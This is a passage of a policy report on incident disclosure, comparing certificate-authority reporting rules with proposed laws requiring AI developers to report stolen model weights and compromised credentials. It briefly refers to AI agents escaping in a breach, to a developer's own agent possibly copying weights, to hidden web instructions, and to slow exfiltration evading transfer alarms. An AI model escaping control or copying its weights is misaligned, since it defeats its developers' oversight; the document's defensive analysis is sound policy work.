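The Dutch Safety Board, which investigates accidents and disasters, also held an inquiry. Computable reports that it examined how public bodies managed digital security, rather than the break-in itself. These bodies had no plan for what to do if a certificate supplier became untrustworthy. Switching immediately could have stopped data flowing in the courts and the tax office, and replacing all the certificates took months. The board also wanted the culture around reporting incidents to change. The interior minister replied in Ministerie van BZK's *Reactie op het onderzoeksrapport van de Onderzoeksraad voor de Veiligheid* (2012) that the telecoms regulator had urged every certificate provider to report security incidents, and that a law on breach reporting was coming.

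### What an authority has to publish now

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) requires certificate authorities to disclose incidents publicly "regardless of perceived impact". An incident is any breach of the policy, or anything else that may affect the authority's integrity or trustworthiness. This covers far more than the American state laws on frontier AI, whose reporting requirements mostly apply only when someone has suffered harm.

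The format and deadlines come from the Common CA Database (CCADB), which several browser makers share. CCADB's *Incident Reporting Guidelines* (2023), last revised in March 2026, set out these steps:

| Step | Deadline | What the authority publishes |
|---|---|---|
| First report | 72 hours after it becomes aware of the incident | The known impact, and whether it has contained the problem |
| Full report | 14 days after the first disclosure | A timeline, the root causes, the lessons and a list of action items |
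| Replies to questions | 7 days | An answer, or a date for one |
| Progress updates | Normally every 7 days, unless a browser maker sets another date | Progress on the action items |
| Closure | When every action item is complete and no question is outstanding | A summary of the incident and the repairs |

The timeline has to start before the discovery and include any earlier changes that contributed to the incident. For each cause, the authority has to explain why nobody noticed it sooner, including any signals it missed. Under these rules, a full report on the Hugging Face break-in should have included the two earlier warnings that OpenAI's first account left out.

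Each root cause needs at least one action item, with a due date and a way to judge whether it worked. The actions must help prevent another incident, not just end the current one. The template also has a section headed "Where we got lucky", for things that limited the damage but might not next time.

Certificate authorities file their reports on Bugzilla, Mozilla's public system for tracking faults. Anyone with good evidence can open a report about an authority, and anyone can ask questions about an existing one, without giving their real name. If an authority refused to answer some questions, as ICANN did about its portal, it would have an open report on Bugzilla, where browser makers could see the unanswered questions. The CCADB also encourages the authority's auditors to check that its account is accurate.

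Certificate authorities first report serious break-ins and stolen keys confidentially. Mozilla's *CA/Vulnerability Disclosure* gives an authority 24 hours to tell Mozilla privately. Once the authority has dealt with the danger, it must publish a separate report without the sensitive details. This is sensible, but the authority still has some room to delay, because the public report has no fixed deadline and the authority approves its contents. Google partly addresses the lack of a deadline by requiring any authority with an undisclosed incident to provide a timetable for publication.

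### A missing sentence at Let's Encrypt

Most public reports concern broken rules rather than break-ins. In August 2026, Let's Encrypt (2026), a non-profit authority that issues free certificates, reported that its written policy didn't state that it follows Google's rules. Google had required every authority's policy to include this statement since 15 June. Let's Encrypt had put the requirement on its list of changes but missed the deadline.

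In a preliminary report of a few lines, Let's Encrypt explained the omission, cited the section of Google's policy it had broken, and described how it found out. Its software for tracking such reports had picked up one that Google Trust Services, Google's own certificate authority, had filed about a similar failure. Let's Encrypt promised a full report by 24 August.

The missing sentence probably harmed nobody, but the case shows how one authority's report can lead another to find the same fault. Frequent small reports also make it less embarrassing to file one. In Google's *Chrome Browser Update* (2024), a presentation to the industry, the Chrome team said it wanted incident reporting to be "boring". The CCADB likewise tells readers to judge an authority more by the quality of its reports than by their number.

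The deadlines also apply to small incidents. SECOM (2026), a Japanese certificate authority, gave in its report of 24 August the hour at which it considered itself aware of a problem that Google had emailed it about. It added that it had also met the 72-hour deadline counting from when the email arrived. IdenTrust's *Full Incident Report for bug 2016585 was not published within 14 days*, published in March 2026, covers the late publication of an earlier report as an incident in itself.

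### How poor reports cost Entrust its place

On 27 June 2024, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established American authority. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of compliance failures, broken promises to improve, and a lack of measurable progress after public incident reports, although nobody had stolen a signing key.

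Entrust's chief executive, Todd Wilkinson, assured customers that the events had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. Even if that was true, it did not answer Google's complaint. A month earlier, the Chrome team had told certificate authorities that it considers more than the security impact of an incident. It also considers whether the authority understands the cause, commits to a convincing repair by a set date, and has kept its earlier promises. Because Entrust had made its promises in public, anyone could check whether it had kept them. Google still let the pattern continue for six years before acting.

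Google also reduced the harm to Entrust's customers. Chrome continued to accept certificates issued up to 11 November 2024 until they expired, which gave website owners more than four months to find another supplier, while DigiNotar's customers had only days.

Google used the same method against Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, with a cut-off date of 31 July 2025. Google's *[INFORMATIONAL] Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) cites "patterns of concerning behavior observed over the past year" as the reason.

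Browser makers act much faster when users are in immediate danger. On 17 October 2026, a researcher proved to them that he had the signing keys behind eight certificates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian authority. Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm* reports that all eight keys were numbers below 256, and one was 4, so an attacker could guess them almost at once. Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates within hours. Apple followed on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

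The public announcement came on 20 October, according to Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují*. Announcing the flaw on the first day would have alerted attackers to it while many devices still accepted the certificates. Google and Mozilla also decided to remove the eMudhra root certificate that the eight certificates depended on, because of the weak keys rather than poor reporting.

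### Browser makers answer to almost nobody

When Mozilla announced that it had removed DigiNotar, a commenter named Ken Dawber complained that Mozilla was acting as "judge, jury and executioner" and that innocent customers would suffer. Daniel Veditz of Mozilla replied that DigiNotar had no right to be in Mozilla's products and that users who disagreed could choose another browser.

Veditz's answer works for users but not for certificate authorities. An authority can't sell many certificates that fail in Chrome, the most widely used browser, even if other browsers accept them. Google's *Apply for Inclusion* (2025) states that Google adds and removes authorities "at its sole discretion" and need not justify its decisions on applications. The page offers no independent appeal. Google also has a conflict of interest, because its own certificate authority, Google Trust Services, competes with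 the authorities it judges.

The public reports limit this power somewhat, since outsiders can read the evidence and judge whether a removal was fair. They can do this best when the browser maker explains its reasoning. In comments published by Information Security Buzz, Trey Ford, Bugcrowd's security chief, contrasted Google's 2025 announcement with Mozilla's detailed explanation of its decision to drop Entrust.

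ICANN has the opposite weakness, because outsiders can challenge its decisions but have not been able to make it publish a full report. A company that wanted to force AI developers to publish reports could combine the two approaches by giving written reasons for any penalty and letting the developer appeal to someone independent.

### Who could do the same to an AI developer

No company controls access to AI developers' customers as completely as browser makers control access to websites' visitors. Several have part of that power:

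| Party | What it could withdraw | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | Computing power, or a place in its catalogue of models | It may own part of the developer or compete with it |
| App store | The developer's phone app | Customers can still use the website, and businesses can connect directly |
| Large customer | Its next contract | The developer may be able to do without it |
| Government buyer | Approval to sell to public bodies | Agencies may already depend on the model |

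An AI developer that refuses one customer's publication clause can still sell to others, whereas certificate authorities can't avoid the browser makers' rules, which apply to all of them. Large AI customers could get closer to the browser makers' leverage by adopting a common report format and deadlines, with each customer deciding separately whether to keep buying. A joint boycott would be riskier because it might break competition law.

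Website owners could leave Entrust because many other authorities sell almost identical certificates. But only a few developers make frontier models, and a business that has built its products on one may need months to switch. The Dutch government's trouble in replacing DigiNotar suggests that a customer that depends on a developer would be reluctant to carry out a threat to leave.

Cloud providers often depend on AI developers too. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and all three sell computing power to AI developers. A cloud provider that cut off a developer over a missing report would lose revenue and reduce the value of its investment. Google also makes competing models, so a developer might suspect its motives.

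A smaller penalty would be easier to impose. Suppose Northmere, the invented developer whose weights were stolen, sells its models through a cloud provider's catalogue. The provider could refuse to list Northmere's next model until Northmere published its overdue report, while existing customers kept the models they already used. This resembles Chrome's treatment of Entrust. It would matter to Northmere because developers earn much of their money from new models. A government buyer could apply the same rule to new purchases.

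No such penalty would make the stolen model safe. Chrome's block on eMudhra's certificates made the guessable keys useless against Chrome's users, although Mint's *Google, Apple and Mozilla block 8 eMudhra certificates over weak keys* (2026) notes that old operating systems and smart home devices may still accept the certificates. A cloud provider has no similar way to stop a thief from running Northmere's model on private machines.

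This difference also affects whether the threat is believable. Browser makers protect their own users by removing a dangerous authority, so they have a reason to do it even if it is inconvenient. A customer that leaves Northmere after the theft is no safer from the thief. Its main reason to leave would be to make developers report next time, and it might decide that this was someone else's job.

Browser makers can also catch many failures that an authority has not reported. Chrome requires authorities to record certificates in public logs before issuing them. Anyone can search the logs, but failures can go unnoticed if nobody does. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued 12 certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission, and Cloudflare admits that it should have noticed sooner. A theft of model weights leaves no public record,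 so a cloud provider or government buyer that demanded reports would also need a right to inspect the developer's logs or send in an auditor.

A gatekeeper can't force a company to comply if the company is willing to leave. Firmaprofesional (2026), a Spanish certificate authority, reported that some of its certificates broke a new Chrome rule. It chose to let Chrome phase out that group of certificates rather than replace them. An AI developer that earned little from a cloud catalogue or government contracts could likewise give them up and keep its incident report private.

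## Writing a rule for stolen weights and compromised credentials

A rule for stolen weights should require a report as soon as the developer has good reason to suspect that someone has copied them or could have done so. The laws in California, New York and Illinois require a report of stolen weights only after an injury. Credentials need a narrower test, because companies lose passwords and keys all the time and most of these losses do no harm.

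A legislature could pass such a rule, and a cloud provider or large customer could put one in a contract. Either could start from wording that American lawmakers have already drafted, although that wording provides for reports to regulators rather than to the public.

### What lawmakers have drafted

An earlier New York State Senate text of the RAISE Act had a much broader trigger than the version that takes effect in January. It covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a frontier model's weights. The incident didn't have to hurt anyone, but it had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

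The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill written by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, also covers failed attempts. It would require a report on unauthorised access to weights, on their theft, and on any attempted theft that the developer reasonably thinks had a "credible prospect" of success. The bill's phrase, "had a credible prospect of obtaining", is missing its ending, so anyone who borrows it will need to complete it. A separate clause covers near misses, where only luck or someone else's action prevented an incident that would have posed a serious risk.

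The simplest trigger is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. It covers any "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights. The wording is almost the same as California's but omits the condition about death or injury. Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. The full text had not appeared ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), so the trigger may still change.

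| Proposal | What starts the duty | First deadline | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, earlier text | Theft, access, release or escape of weights, with evidence of increased risk | 72 hours | Replaced by a narrower text |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Access, theft or a credible attempt | 7 days | Introduced in the House |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Access, modification or exfiltration | 72 hours | In a House committee; revision announced |
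| AI Kill Switch Act | Certain incidents outside structured testing | 15 days | In a House committee |
| SAFE AI Act | Not defined in the sponsors' announcement | Not given in the announcement | Discussion draft |

PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that Moran had introduced his bill, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) says the AI Kill Switch Act would cover only systems offered to third parties and would exclude incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". A rule for weights should not copy the testing exclusion, because a thief can take a model from a test server as easily as from any other.

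*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) says the SAFE AI Act will include mandatory incident reporting. A rival Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, would require developers to get approval before releasing advanced models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Bills that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, possibly with different wording.

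### Choosing a trigger

One advantage of the earlier RAISE wording is that it filters out thefts that hardly matter. For example, when a customer's employee leaked an old Mistral model in 2024, the danger to the public was probably small. But the wording requires a developer to judge how dangerous a theft is before it has to report the theft, and the developer has an interest in concluding that the danger is small.

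A rule works better if it specifies in advance which models it covers. The FRONTIER Act does this by computing power, which a developer knows when it finishes training. Moran's bill would have the Secretary of Commerce designate models, giving particular weight to what they can do. That could cover a small model with dangerous abilities, but nobody would have to report anything until the Secretary had issued the regulations, which could take 180 days. A rule could start with computing power and let a regulator add models later.

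Once the rule has settled which models it covers, the trigger can be short. The developer would have to report when it has reasonable grounds to suspect that a person or program, without permission, has:

- copied, moved or released all or part of a covered model's weights
- gained access that would have allowed it to copy them
- made an attempt that had a credible prospect of success

The rule includes the words "or program" because a developer's own agent could copy the weights. The first two events should lead to a public report. A failed attempt should normally lead only to a report to the regulator, since no one outside the developer needs to prepare for a stolen model. Other developers may still need a private warning about the method.

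### Testing the trigger on hard cases

The three texts differ on the cases below, assuming that each covers the model and its developer. Under the earlier RAISE text, every "yes" also depends on evidence of increased risk.

| Case | RAISE, earlier text | Moran's bill | FRONTIER Act, July text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies half the weights | Yes | Probably, as an attempt | Yes |
| A thief copies an encrypted file but not its key | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |
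| An employee with lawful access takes a copy | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| A stolen key could have opened the weights, but there are no logs | Probably not | Unclear | Unclear |
| The developer publishes the weights by mistake | Yes | Probably | Unclear |
| Someone downloads an openly released model | No | No | No |
| Someone copies a model's behaviour through its public interface | Possibly, as unauthorised use | No | No |

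Someone with half of a model's weights usually can't run it, but may return for the rest. The FRONTIER Act defines a model weight as a single numerical parameter, so copying one number out of a trillion would technically require a report. Moran's much narrower definition covers only material sufficient to reproduce the model or enable its use. A good rule would cover any part large enough to help someone rebuild the model, and would add together the parts copied over a year. Otherwise, a thief who took 5% of the weights on each of 20 nights might never trigger it.

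If a thief steals encrypted weights, the developer could reasonably be excused from publishing a report if it can show that the thief did not reach the decryption key, since the file is useless without it. The developer should still tell the regulator, because the thief can keep the file and steal the key later. If that happens, the duty to publish should start. This exception should not apply to weights taken from the memory of a machine running the model, where they are normally unencrypted.

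A rule that covers only "unauthorised access" may miss theft by an employee who is allowed to open the files. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that a police officer who searched a database in exchange for money had not broken the federal computer crime law, because he was allowed to use the database. A developer's lawyer could try a similar argument about an engineer who copies weights to her own drive. The earlier RAISE text avoids this problem by including "misappropriation". A rule can also avoid it by covering any copying the developer did not permit, even if the person was allowed to open the file.

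The hardest case is when someone steals a key that could have opened the weights and no usable logs exist. The developer then has no evidence either way about whether anyone used the key. If the rule requires proof of access, a developer with poor records will report less than one with good records. The rule should therefore presume that someone used the key unless the developer can show otherwise.

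The rule is easier to write for openly released weights, because downloading what a developer has published isn't theft. The rule should exempt only the exact version released. A developer may publish a model with safety training and keep another version without it, and the theft of the private version could be much more dangerous. A company that fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result secret should also have a duty to report if its version meets the threshold. Moran's bill would cover such a company if its changes brought the model up to the threshold.

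People can also imitate a model without obtaining its weights by sending it a great many questions and training another model on the answers, which is called distillation. The earlier RAISE text treated a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model, so theft of the distilled model could have required a report. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) lists the copying of weights and "systematic querying" separately. This is sensible because distillation happens through thousands of ordinary requests and produces a different, often weaker, model. If a rule treated distillation as theft of weights, it would be unclear when the reporting period began.

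### How long it takes to copy a model

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. Copying it takes about 22 hours over a connection of 100 megabits per second and about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits per second.

| Connection speed | Time to copy one terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 9 days |
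| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |

These times are for a connection that runs at full speed without interruption. A version compressed to half a byte per parameter would take half as long to copy, and one stored at two bytes per parameter would take twice as long.

A patient thief can use a very slow connection. The median espionage intrusion in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for 122 days. Copying a terabyte in that time takes less than one megabit per second, less than many video calls use. An alarm for sudden large transfers would not catch such a slow transfer, so a developer also has to track how much data has left over weeks or months.

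### Which lost credentials matter

An engineer who accidentally posts the password for an empty test account has technically caused a credential compromise. If a regulator received a report on every such mistake, it would soon struggle to find the serious incidents. How serious a compromise is depends on what the credential could reach, how long it worked while exposed, and whether the developer can rule out its use.

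The rule should treat a compromised credential as giving access to everything its holder could have obtained with it, even if that took several steps. For example, a key that cannot open the weights may still let someone create an account that can, and the rule should count that as access to the weights.

The length of exposure limits how much a thief could have copied. If a key was public for ten minutes and the developer's systems could send out at most one gigabit per second, a thief could have copied at most 75 gigabytes, or 7.5% of the one-terabyte model. But cancelling the original key does not end the exposure if the thief used it to make another. The exposure period should run until the developer has cancelled every credential the thief could have made with the original key.

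To rule out use of a stolen credential, the developer needs logs that cover the whole period and record file reads as well as logins. The logs also have to be stored where someone with that credential could not alter them. At DigiNotar, the intruder tampered with the signing servers' logs, so a missing entry proved little.

| What the credential could reach | If the developer can rule out use | If it cannot |
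|---|---|---|
| Test systems or public data | Internal record | Internal record |
| A customer's account | Notification to the customer | Notification to the customer, with any signs of misuse |
| Another organisation's systems | Notification to that organisation within 24 hours | The same, and a regulator report |
| Model weights, software signing keys or the controls on agents | A line in a yearly regulator report | A regulator report within 72 hours, then publication |

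Under this scheme, developers do not have to report most leaked keys to a regulator. They must report a leaked key to the weights if they cannot rule out that someone used it, even if they think that unlikely. This gives developers a reason to use keys that expire quickly and to keep good logs, since both make it easier to show that no one used a leaked key.

### Setting the clock

A quick report helps people respond to a theft, for example by cancelling other keys or asking a hosting company to preserve the machine that received the file. No reporting deadline can stop the copying, because at 10 gigabits per second a thief could copy the one-terabyte model 108 times in 24 hours.

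| Deadline | Where lawmakers use it | Strength | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | FRONTIER Act, for telling the police of an imminent danger to life | Others may still be able to cancel stolen keys | The developer knows very little |
| 72 hours | FRONTIER Act and the earlier RAISE text | The developer can usually name the model and the systems involved | The cause is often unknown |
| 7 days | Moran's bill | Time for a more reliable account | A thief has a week to use related credentials |
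| 15 days | AI Kill Switch Act and California's law | Least disruption to the response | Too slow for a first warning |

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the think tank CSIS, compares state, European and company frameworks, noting that some set a single reporting deadline while others vary it by severity. Arnold and Llerena think many incidents, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, may allow longer deadlines. Where a fast report would interfere with the response, they suggest a simple notice first, then a thorough report once the developer has resolved the incident or if officials ask for one.

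Their approach also suits stolen weights, but the thorough report needs a date of its own. Moran's bill requires supplemental reports as important information becomes available, without a final deadline. A developer could go on investigating for a year and still comply. A staged rule could work like this:

| Stage | Time after reasonable suspicion | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | 24 hours | The regulator, and anyone who needs to cancel a credential or protect a system |
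| First report | 72 hours | The regulator |
| Public warning | 7 days | Everyone |
| Full post-incident report | 30 days | The regulator, with a redacted version for everyone |
| Updates | Every 30 days until the repairs are complete | The regulator and everyone |

The 30-day limit for the full report is a judgement call. Certificate authorities have 14 days, but most of their reports concern broken rules, and reconstructing a break-in is harder. If the developer does not know the cause after 30 days, it should publish what it has found and mark the cause as unknown. The developer could delay or shorten either public document only on grounds the rule allows.

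When the reporting deadline starts matters as much as how many hours it allows. Moran's bill, the FRONTIER Act and the earlier RAISE text all start the clock when the developer has grounds for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which is better than waiting for confirmation. Developers and critics can still disagree about when that point came, as the warnings before the Hugging Face breach show. The rule should therefore require the developer to record when each relevant alert arrived and who reviewed it, and to include those alerts in the report.

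The rule also needs to cover alerts that reach someone other than the developer first. Cloud providers, outside evaluators and large customers may all hold copies of the weights. The rule should make developers require them, by contract, to pass on a suspected theft within 24 hours. If an outsider emails the developer, the developer's deadline should run from the time the email arrives. Otherwise, a developer could extend the deadline by not reading its messages.

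### What the report has to contain

The FRONTIER Act would require no more detail than the state laws do, although officials could add requirements later. Moran's list is better because it includes any known or suspected attacker, the route they took, the weakness they used and the safeguard that failed. But neither bill requires the developer to identify the people affected or give a full timeline.

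Arnold and Llerena's questions about the Hugging Face breach, some of which came from the researcher Stephen Casper, are a better starting point. Most have a close equivalent for stolen weights or credentials.

| Question about the Hugging Face breach | What a report on weights or credentials should give |
|---|---|
| How hard was it for the agents to escape? | How the thief got in, which safeguards failed and how much skill the theft required |
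| What instructions and incentives did the agents have? | The agent's task and instructions, if an agent was responsible; otherwise what the developer knows about the attacker |
| How did the models' safeguards differ from those of public models? | The version taken, its dangerous abilities and the safeguards missing from the copy |
| How did OpenAI detect the breach, and how long did that take? | A timeline that starts with the first known access and includes earlier alerts |
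| How difficult was it to stop? | When the developer cancelled each credential and closed each way in |
| Had anything similar happened before? | Related incidents and near misses from the previous two years |
| How quickly did OpenAI alert those affected? | The date of every notification and regulator report |
| When will testing restart, and with what safeguards? | Each repair, its due date and any work that remains suspended |
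| Is any harm continuing? | Whether a copy may still be in the thief's hands |
| What remains uncertain? | Gaps in the logs and questions the developer cannot answer |

A report on stolen weights also needs to cover how much of the model the thief took, in what form, and whether the thief has the software needed to run it. It should include practical advice for readers, such as which keys to replace or which kind of attack the stolen model makes easier.

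The rule should require an answer to each of these questions but accept "unknown" as an answer. If Northmere, the hypothetical developer with the careless contractor, left out the number of people who might have used a key, readers could not tell whether it had checked.

### Northmere's theft, day by day

Suppose this rule is in force when a thief steals Northmere's newest model, which has a trillion parameters at one byte each. On Sunday 7 March 2027, the thief uses the contractor's key to send the whole file out at one gigabit per second, which takes a little over two hours. An analyst notices the transfer at 10 am on Tuesday 9 March.

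| Day | What Northmere learns | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, Tuesday | The transfer matches the size of the model | Cancels the key; the clock starts at 10 am |
| 1, Wednesday | The contractor also works for another developer | Warns the regulator, the contractor and the other developer before 10 am |
| 3, Friday | The file was not encrypted, and the thief also copied customers' details | Sends its first report, with the cause marked as unknown |
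| 5, Sunday | An alert about the key arrived on 4 March, and nobody followed it up | Tells the regulator |
| 7, Tuesday | It has found no other way in | Publishes a one-page warning and notifies its 40,000 customers |
| 12, Sunday | The thief had created a second key, which still works | Cancels it, tells the regulator within 24 hours and corrects the public warning |
| 30, Thursday | The contractor's keys never expired | Publishes the redacted post-incident report |
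| 60, Saturday | All contractors now use keys that last 12 hours | Publishes an update |

An unexplained transfer of the right size to an outside address is enough for reasonable suspicion, so Northmere does not need to prove on Tuesday that the thief has a working model. If the file turns out to be something else, Northmere can withdraw the report.

The other developer benefits most from the early warning, because it can cancel the contractor's access on Wednesday, before anyone knows how the thief stole the key. Northmere would have until Friday to file its report under the FRONTIER Act, and until the following Tuesday under Moran's bill. Neither would require Northmere to warn the other developer directly.

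The public warning on day 7 names the model, states that an unknown person probably has a complete copy, and describes the attacks the model could assist. Northmere writes that it has closed the way in, which turns out to be wrong. Publishing early makes such mistakes more likely, but the rule requires a correction, so the public learns of this one five days later.

The alert of 4 March is a harder case. It showed someone using the contractor's key from an unfamiliar country, three days before the theft. A critic could argue that Northmere had reasonable grounds to suspect a compromise and should have sent its first warning on 5 March. Northmere could reply that unfamiliar logins are common. The rule can't settle that argument in advance, but it ensures that the alert appears in the report, so the regulator and the public can consider it.

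The key was 14 months old, but Northmere keeps its logs for only 90 days. The company knows what happened that Sunday but cannot rule out that someone used the key during the first 11 months. It has to disclose this in the full report and list the files the key could have opened during that time.

If criminals use the stolen model against a hospital in November, the hospital will have had almost eight months' warning, though it may not have prepared or its preparations may fail.

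### Objections to a broad duty

Developers may report every minor scare to protect themselves, and officials may miss serious incidents as a result. The thresholds for credentials should prevent much of this over-reporting, but nobody knows how many reports such a rule would produce, because no rule like it has been in force. Arnold and Llerena argue that a short, simple report can cover more kinds of incident than a demanding one. They also want officials to be able to adjust the list of reportable events as experience shows which are informative. A regulator that receives hundreds of identical reports about harmless keys should be able to stop requiring them.

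The cost of reporting is easier to justify for stolen weights than for most incidents, because a developer that loses its most valuable asset will investigate anyway, and Arnold and Llerena point out that most of the expense comes from producing the information rather than sharing it. The burden could still be heavy for a small company, since the FRONTIER Act's reporting duty has no minimum revenue. Authorities could reduce that burden by accepting the same form. At least one large developer accepts mandatory reporting in principle. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the company's draft, which would require developers to report major safety incidents to the Commerce Department. However, Anthropic has an interest in the details, and its draft would override some state reporting laws.

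Filling in forms in the first hours of a break-in takes security staff away from more urgent work. This is a good argument against demanding a full account within 72 hours, but a weak one against requiring a warning of a few lines, which the developer can assign to someone who isn't trying to remove the intruder. Officials can help by at first asking only for what someone needs to know immediately.

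The most serious objection to the rule is that it gives developers a reason not to look for thefts. A company that never checks its outgoing traffic may never have grounds to suspect one. Arnold and Llerena see the same danger in rules that tie reporting to risk assessments but set no minimum standard for them. The rule should therefore also require developers to log every access to the weights and every large or prolonged transfer, and to keep the logs for at least two years. The AI Kill Switch Act contains a related duty to preserve forensic records, including weights and telemetry (the data a system records about its own operation), according to *House Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill Following OpenAI*, from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

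Moran's bill is meant to make reporting less risky for the developer. Nobody could use a report as evidence against the developer that submitted it, and governments could not use the information to regulate or penalise that developer, except to enforce the reporting duty or deal with a danger to the public. Victims could still sue using evidence from elsewhere. This protection might persuade a nervous company to report promptly, but it would also stop a state from acting on an admission of gross carelessness. It also fits poorly with publication, because courts would have to decide whether facts in a public report count as evidence from elsewhere. A narrower protection would cover the 24-hour warning and the first report, which the developer writes before it knows much, but not the full report.

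## Deciding what may be kept confidential and for how long

A developer whose model weights have been stolen can have good reasons to withhold parts of its report for a time, but it seldom has a good reason to hide the theft itself. However, most reporting laws that cover AI developers allow the whole report to stay confidential and set no date for releasing it.

### Seven reasons for secrecy

| Reason | What the developer may withhold | From whom | When the reason ends |
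|---|---|---|---|
| Unfixed vulnerability | How to exploit the flaw | Everyone except those who can repair it or protect themselves | When users have had time to install a repair, or after 90 days |
| Criminal investigation | Facts that would warn a suspect | The public | After the arrest or police operation, or on the date in the police's request |
| National security | Facts that would be dangerous to publish | The public, and sometimes other companies | On a date that a senior official sets |
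| Trade secrets | How the developer designed and trained the model | Competitors and the public | When the information becomes public or loses its value |
| Personal data | Names and details of individuals | Anyone who does not need them | Usually never |
| Legal privilege | Lawyers' advice | Everyone outside the company | Usually never, but it does not cover the facts |
| Embarrassment | Nothing | Nobody | Not applicable |

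A detailed account of an unrepaired flaw could help the next thief. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Landmark SEC Rule Requires Cybersecurity Risk and Incident Disclosures* raises this objection to the Securities and Exchange Commission's rule for listed companies, which can require a company to publish before it has contained an incident. But a developer can disclose that someone has stolen a model without explaining how to do it again. Some weaknesses in AI models may never be completely repaired. For example, models that read web pages can follow malicious instructions hidden there. Keeping a flaw secret until it is repaired could therefore mean keeping it secret forever, so a rule also needs a fixed time limit. Security researchers often allow 90 days before publishing a flaw.

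Police may not want a suspect to know that the company has noticed the theft. When the SEC was drafting its rule, many companies asked for a delay during any police investigation. According to the SEC, one law firm replied that police "seldom (if ever)" put such a request in writing under state breach laws. A rule that accepts only written requests with an end date would probably delay few reports. An investigation alone should not justify a delay, because police can often continue investigating after the public knows about the theft.

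If a foreign intelligence service steals a frontier model, the theft threatens national security, but disclosing it may not. The Department of Justice's *Material Cybersecurity Incident Delay Determinations* (2023) describes how American officials decide whether a listed company may delay its public filing about an incident. They consider whether the disclosure itself would be dangerous, for instance by revealing a confidential source or warning the target of a planned operation. They can also let the company delay only part of the information, such as the nature of the incident but not its date.

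Trade secrets have no fixed lifetime, so redactions that protect them should be reviewed regularly, perhaps every two years, because AI methods become outdated quickly and rivals often publish similar ones.

Personal data is easier to handle because readers seldom need names. If a thief used an engineer's key, for example, her job and level of access matter more than her name, and naming her could discourage other staff from admitting mistakes. A victim organisation has a weaker claim to anonymity if it is a public body or if its users need to protect themselves.

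Legal privilege does not cover the underlying facts, as the US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). Judges have disagreed about whether privilege covers investigators' reports. A rule can avoid that dispute by requiring the developer to write a new account of the facts instead of handing over the investigators' report.

Companies can claim one of the other reasons for confidentiality when they really want to avoid embarrassment. For example, Northmere, the invented developer whose weights a thief copied in March 2027, ignored an alert three days before the theft. It might try to withhold that fact as a "security detail". A reviewer should ask whether publishing the passage would help a thief or a competitor, and keep it in the report if it would help only critics.

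### How long existing laws allow secrecy

| Law | What can stay confidential | Who else may receive it | When confidentiality ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The whole incident report | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | No date |
| New York's RAISE Act | The whole incident report | Other government bodies | No date |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The whole incident report | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies | No date |
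| EU AI Act, Article 78 | Trade secrets and other sensitive information | Other authorities, including some outside the EU | No date |
| SEC rule | Technical detail that would hinder the response; the rest only if the Attorney General approves a delay | Not applicable, because the filing is public | After 120 days at most, unless the SEC extends the delay |
| CIRCIA, once its rule takes effect | The whole incident report | Federal agencies, for limited purposes | No date |

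The three states let officials share incident reports within government but do not require it. California's law, which Counsel Stack reproduces, requires officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets and security before sharing a report. The Illinois General Assembly used the same words. The New York State Legislature made considering these risks optional, and it also kept a report exempt from the state's public-records law after the office has passed it to another agency. However, a state can't exempt a federal agency's copy from the federal Freedom of Information Act. If a state forwarded a report to a federal agency, a journalist could request it from that agency, although the agency might refuse on the ground that it contained confidential business information.

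New York includes the regular summaries of risks from developers' internal use of models among the documents that officials may pass on, but California and Illinois do not. Arnold and Llerena find such limits confusing, because these summaries may contain the information that matters most for national security. They argue that if reports stay in a state agency with little authority, society bears the burden of reporting and gets little of the benefit. They also want governments to be able to inform the public and vulnerable companies where appropriate.

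The state laws contain a better model for redactions, but it applies to the safety frameworks that developers publish. A developer may redact only what it must for reasons such as trade secrets or security. It must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction and keep the full text for five years, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*. Nothing requires it to release the redacted text when the five years end.

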